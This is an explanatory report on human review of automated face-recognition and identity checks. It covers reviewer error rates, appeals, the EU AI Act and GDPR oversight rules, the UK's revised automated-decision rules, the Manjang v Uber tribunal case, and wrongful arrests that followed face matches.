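Reviewer A corrects 60 per cent of the software's errors (the rescue rate) and makes 4 per cent of its correct results wrong (the spoil rate). Reviewer B's rates are 10 and 1.4 per cent. Both make the software's results slightly worse overall. But A corrects 25 more errors than B and introduces 25 more, so A is the better reviewer if the corrected errors involve impostors and the new ones involve honest customers who only have to send another picture. The supervisor can calculate these rates only when the right answer is known, as it is for test cases and for real cases that somebody has since resolved.

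Real outcomes arrive late. For example, a bank may discover an impostor months after the check, when a loan goes unpaid or the real owner of the identity complains. NIST recommends that organisations relying on an identity check report the results of fraud investigations to whoever carried it out, including cases where they found no fraud. These outcomes are more realistic than planted cases but incomplete, because a successful impostor may never be found and an honest person who was refused may go to another bank.

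A random audit of accepted cases would fill part of the gap but add work. If one accepted applicant in 10,000 is an impostor, an audit of 1,000 cases has less than a 10 per cent chance of including one. Audits are therefore more useful for finding careless work than for measuring rare fraud.

Differences in reviewers' error rates between demographic groups are also hard to measure. NIST limits such differences for face comparison software but not for human reviewers. Suppose reviewers wrongly reject 4 per cent of honest applicants in one group and 5 per cent in another. A supervisor would need about 6,700 honest applicants from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. No single reviewer will handle that many soon, so the supervisor has to pool the team's results. The organisation also has to record sensitive information, such as sex, age and skin tone, to make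 the comparison.

Random assignment makes these comparisons fairer, because no reviewer gets all the hard cases. It also makes it harder for an applicant to steer a case to a dishonest employee. NIST requires controls against such collusion.

The supervisor needs a log of what the system showed the reviewer: the pictures at their displayed size, the score, the threshold, any warning or explanation, and the software version. If the reviewer gave an answer before seeing the verdict, the log should keep both answers. Without this log, nobody can later tell whether a wrong acceptance came from a bad picture, a misleading explanation or carelessness. ETSI requires providers to store their records securely against tampering and delete them after a set period. However, the log can't show what the reviewer looked at or thought, and it creates another store of face pictures that could be stolen.

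The supervisor should monitor the detector as closely as they monitor the human reviewers. A sudden fall in confirmed fakes could mean that attackers have given up, or that they have found something the detector misses. Adding new kinds of fakes to the test cases is one of the few ways to tell which has happened.

### When the refused person is honest

Where morphs are rare, almost everyone affected by the advice to reject the application and keep the file as evidence of possible fraud would be innocent. It would be fairer to pause the application while the office obtains a trusted photograph. If that photograph resolves the doubt, the office should record that, or the old alert may prejudice the next reviewer years later.

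A refused applicant needs another way to prove their identity. One route is a trusted referee. NIST also recommends accepting references, who can vouch for an applicant. A reference must first prove their own identity to at least the same standard as the applicant. These routes matter most to people with few documents, such as victims of identity theft or people who are homeless.

She also needs a reason she can act on, such as "We could not confirm that your uploaded photograph is unaltered, so please have a new one taken at one of these offices," rather than just "Verification failed." The notice can leave out the score and the suspected fault, which would help an attacker prepare the next attempt. NIST requires services to prevent unsuccessful applicants from working out which of their details were correct, so the notice should focus on what evidence would help.

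A new reviewer should then decide the appeal without first seeing the earlier reviewer's conclusion, for the same reasons that favour a blind second review. The applicant should also be able to add evidence, since a new reviewer with the same bad picture may well make the same mistake. Because attackers can appeal too, the alternative route has to be as demanding as the normal one, and NIST requires the options a service offers to give comparable assurance overall. An in-person visit with an old passport and a fingerprint check meets that requirement much better than a third selfie.

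NIST also requires services to make complaints easy and to assess whether the process resolves them. The number of successful appeals is a poor measure by itself. If 20 of 100 refused applicants appeal and 15 succeed, the supervisor learns that about 15 refusals were wrong, but almost nothing about the 80 people who didn't appeal. Offering a random sample of those 80 a free appointment would show how many honest people had given up, though some wouldn't reply.

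## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

European law often requires that a person be able to change the outcome of an automated identity check, but it sets almost no standard for how accurate that person must be. The two main EU laws are the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs what organisations do with personal data. In the United States, much depends on the Constitution and on local police policy.

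### Human oversight in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text as of July 2026, requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must let those people understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, overrule it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

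Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since the labels in Fysh and Bindemann's experiment influenced even the students who were trying to ignore them.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

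### Which results need two people?

Article 14 also has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means finding out who people are, usually at a distance, without their active involvement. An example is searching a database for the face of a burglar caught on a security camera. Nobody may act on the result until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. According to a recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the two can work for different organisations, and one of them can be the system's operator.

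In the study by Edakoth and colleagues, volunteers wrongly confirmed 21 per cent of false matches on the closest lookalikes. If two people each had that error rate and their errors were independent, both would confirm about 4 per cent of false matches (0.21 × 0.21). In practice the figure would be higher because their errors would overlap.

The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception could therefore cover many of the searches in which mistakes do the most damage. But the Act forbids police to rely solely on a search of recorded footage when making a decision that harms someone's legal position.

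One-to-one checks are outside the rule. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, leaves out systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. *Recital 54* applies the same exclusion to checks that give someone access to a service, a device or a building. The European Commission's examples include logging in to a bank account and a roadside check that compares a driver's fingerprint with the one on an identity card. The Act's list of high-risk border systems also leaves out the verification of travel documents.

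A bank's reviewer who compares a selfie with a passport portrait will therefore usually have no role under Article 14, even after December 2027. The exclusion makes some sense because the applicant knows about the check and a one-to-one comparison produces fewer false matches than a search. But it doesn't help an honest person whom the check wrongly rejects. A system could still be high-risk for another reason, for example if an employer uses it to decide whom to dismiss.

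### When is a decision "solely" automated?

The GDPR applies to both kinds of identity check. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a job would count, and being refused a bank account probably would. An e-gate that sends a traveller to an officer has not made the final decision.

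A solely automated decision of this kind is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The rule is stricter if the decision is based on biometric data used to identify people, such as face templates. It then needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in either case.

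An organisation might try to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar arrangement, in which a German lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the lender made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the agency could deny having made a decision, and the lender might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

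Many banks buy identity checks from outside suppliers. If a supplier reports "fail" and the bank's staff reject almost everyone with that result, the supplier's output might count as the decision under the SCHUFA ruling. The case concerned credit scores, so applying it to identity checks is an inference.

Even an ideal reviewer rarely overrules very accurate software, so frequent agreement with it doesn't prove that a review is a formality.

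### More than a formality

The basic test comes from guidelines on Article 22 that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018. Human oversight must be meaningful, not a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, likewise treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human intervention.

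The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gave more detailed guidance in its September 2025 report, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. According to Fox Rothschild's *12 myths about automated decision making systems per the EDPS* (2025), one false assumption is that systems reliably hand unusual cases to a person. Most can't accurately detect their own limits, so they can miss cases such as a morph that passes the face comparison. Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025) adds that reviewers need access to all the necessary information and must be able to act without fear of repercussions.

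In May 2026, the supervisor turned the report into a list of things an organisation can check. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes these:

- A maximum workload for each shift, with no other tasks during reviews.
- Periodic tests of how well reviewers decide without the system.
- Independent review by more than one person when the stakes are high, with a procedure for settling disagreements.
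- Authority to halt the whole system if something seems wrong, without risk of reprisal.
- Records of every overruled decision, and audits that sample different kinds of outcome.

The checklist is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, so banks don't have to follow it. It still gives a much clearer idea of what meaningful review involves than the legislation does. The understaffed passport office in the earlier example would struggle to satisfy the checklist, no matter how well it trained its five reviewers.

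### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened the rule on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that new Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make many solely automated decisions if they provide safeguards, such as a way to contest the result. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, describes this as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

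The change makes less difference to selfie checks than to most decisions. Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance* notes that strict limits remain for sensitive categories of data, including biometric data used to identify people.

The legislation now defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". The amended rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), use the same words. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* explains that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. On that reading, an automated lockout is still a solely automated decision even if a person later reviews it on appeal.

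The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on 31 March 2026. Its accompanying *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations have implemented meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### A courier who asked for a human

Pa Edrissa Manjang delivered food for Uber Eats and had to send selfies to show that nobody else was using his account. On 30 April 2021, Uber closed the account and told him he had failed a face check. He replied that the algorithm seemed racist and asked for a person to look at his photographs.

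Much of what is known about the closure comes from Uber's version of events in the Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022). Couriers could choose whether software or people checked each selfie. If they chose people, three specialists compared the selfie with the profile photo, and two votes for a mismatch counted as a failure. Over about seven months, Manjang passed all 36 of the checks he sent to the software and six of the seven he sent to people. He disputed that Uber's records were complete.

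He failed the check on 1 December 2020, after the reviewers decided that a dark selfie didn't match his profile photo. A second selfie in better light might have settled the matter, but Uber instead asked him to register a substitute, meaning another person who was using his account. It recorded a failure when he didn't. Much later, Uber looked at the dark selfie again and concluded that it probably did show him.

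Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2023) describes how Uber closed a courier's account under an automatic rule, based on one failed photo check five months earlier and four logins that suggested account sharing. Uber argued that the process was not fully automated because either a person had checked the photo or the courier could have asked for a human check. The tribunal still described the decision to close the account as automated.

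Uber's argument would be weak under the UK's current test. The three specialists had judged one photograph, months before the suspicious logins. Nothing the tribunal described suggests that anyone considered whether to close the account before it was closed. But Manjang was suing for race discrimination, so the tribunal didn't have to decide this question.

Uber accepted that the support teams who answered his complaint couldn't see the photo records and never passed his case to the team that could review it. One agent told him that Uber had reviewed his account, but the company later couldn't establish what review, if any, had taken place. It restored his access on 16 September 2021, after four and a half months, and didn't tell him.

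The tribunal refused to dismiss the claim. BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly April 2024* (2024) reports that the two sides settled in March 2024, before a full hearing, so no tribunal decided whether the software was racially biased. The EU has since adopted a directive on platform work that addresses this situation more directly than Article 22 does, by requiring a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account.

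### What must police add to a face match?

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face search had linked a still from the shop's security video to an old driving licence photograph of him. A detective put that photograph in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor, who had seen the thief only on the same video. She picked Williams, and police held him for about 30 hours. Her choice was not independent evidence, because she had only repeated the software's comparison.

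*Williams v. City of Detroit*, from the ACLU, which represented Williams, describes a city with no policy on face recognition at the time and no training for its officers. In a June 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed that police may not hold a lineup based on a face match alone, and that a match followed by a lineup is never enough for an arrest warrant (ACLU, 2024). Both steps require independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

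A lineup adds little evidence after a facial recognition search, as an invented example shows. Suppose a witness picks the culprit 60 per cent of the time when his photograph is in the lineup. The witness might pick an innocent man 5 per cent of the time if a tip about a car led police to him, but 40 per cent of the time if software selected him from millions because of his face.

Suspect found through a tip: odds × 60/5 = odds × 12

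Suspect found through a face search: odds × 60/40 = odds × 1.5

If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, the same choice by the witness raises the chance of guilt to 92 per cent in the first case and 60 per cent in the second. The other photographs can make that choice even less reliable. Police choose them to resemble the suspect, not the culprit, as the ACLU points out in a lawsuit quoted in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026).

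Detroit police told Michigan Public, in *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), that after Williams's arrest they had introduced a policy requiring three independent sign-offs. Extra sign-offs don't help much if everyone relies on the same pictures. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed, again after a face search and a lineup.

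A federal court in Kentucky has since applied a similar principle under the US Constitution. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that police may not arrest someone "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and let Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against a detective continue. The court took the complaint's facts as true, as courts do at this early stage, and other federal courts don't have to follow the ruling.

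### What the officers saw

The table compares Osorio's case with four others. Most of the details come from lawsuits, and the defendants may dispute them.

| Person arrested | What the officer saw | What the officer could have checked | What the officer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osorio, for a crime in Kentucky | A clear picture of the suspect and a police photo of a man with different features | His whereabouts, since he was at work in Nebraska | Declared that the two men matched |
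| Robert Dillon, Florida | Grainy footage and a list of possible matches | His home, over 300 miles away, and number-plate records for his vehicles | Left evidence in his favour out of the warrant application |
| Jalil Richardson, for a crime in Florida | An "85 percent match" | Time cards showing that he was at work | Showed his photo to the witness and the witness's brother |
| Angela Lipps, for a crime in North Dakota | A match to the photo on a fake identity card | Her travel and bank records, and a neck tattoo that the suspect lacked | Presented the match as a positive identification |
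| Jason Killinger, Nevada | A casino's "100 percent" match and valid identity documents in another name | Whether his driving licence was genuine | Phoned a supervisor, then arrested him |

Comparing the faces more carefully might have cleared Osorio and Lipps, but the best evidence for clearing Dillon and Richardson was unrelated to their faces. Richardson spent 86 days in custody although his employer's records could have cleared him.

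The judges who approve arrest warrants are also human reviewers, but they depend on what the police tell them, and can do little to correct a conclusion if that is all they receive. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, the detective in Osorio's case wrote that he had found the photograph "using investigative tools", without mentioning face recognition. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer knew the number-plate records didn't place Dillon's vehicles in the county, but left this out.

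Killinger's case was different because the officer had strong contrary evidence. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer suspected Killinger of conspiring with staff at the state's licensing department. The officer trusted the match so much that he took a valid licence as part of a fraud. He later testified that the arrest should never have happened.

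### Does oversight protect people or excuse the system?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, because they follow wrong advice, overrule right advice and rarely recognize which advice is wrong. The policies still make it easier to adopt a flawed system, because an agency can promise that a person will catch the system's mistakes. When that person fails, the blame falls on the reviewer instead of on those who built or bought the system.

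Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all under Green's proposal and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. A police force, for example, would have to show how many false matches its officers catch in tests. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case.

The Manjang case supports much of this, although Green wrote about governments and Uber is a company. Uber told UKTN (2022) that its system included "robust human review". In the tribunal, it blamed human error for both the rejected selfie and the mishandled complaint. But Uber had also designed a rule that let one doubtful photograph help close an account five months later, and had given complaints to staff who couldn't see the photographs.

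The opposing view is that a human reviewer protects people when they have enough evidence, time and authority. The arrest cases offer some support for this. According to Lipps's lawsuit, as reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. In Osorio's case, the bank teller had the suspect's licence in front of her and the authority to refuse the cheque. She thought the licence looked fake and did not cash it.

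But the officer who arrested Killinger also had evidence and authority, and a supervisor on the phone. The detective in Osorio's case worked under a policy that treated face matches only as leads. Reviewers also need a rule that requires them to use the evidence, and someone to enforce it. We can't tell from these cases how often human review succeeds, because matches that officers rightly discard seldom reach a court or a newspaper.

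Detroit's settlement avoids part of Green's objection because it depends less on anyone's skill at comparing faces or resisting automation bias. It requires the police to have a particular kind of evidence, and a court can check whether they had it. A duty to remain aware of automation bias is much harder to enforce. A bank could adopt a similar rule that it won't close an account over a failed face check until it has a new photograph or evidence that doesn't involve the face.

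Green and the defenders of human review could probably both accept the EDPS's position. Under its checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm is unfit for use, and failures should lead to "systemic reviews, not scapegoating". Courts may influence whether such reviews happen by deciding who pays. Osorio is suing the detective personally. Lipps is suing the detective and the city of Fargo, and a judgment against the city would give it a stronger reason to change how its officers use face searches.
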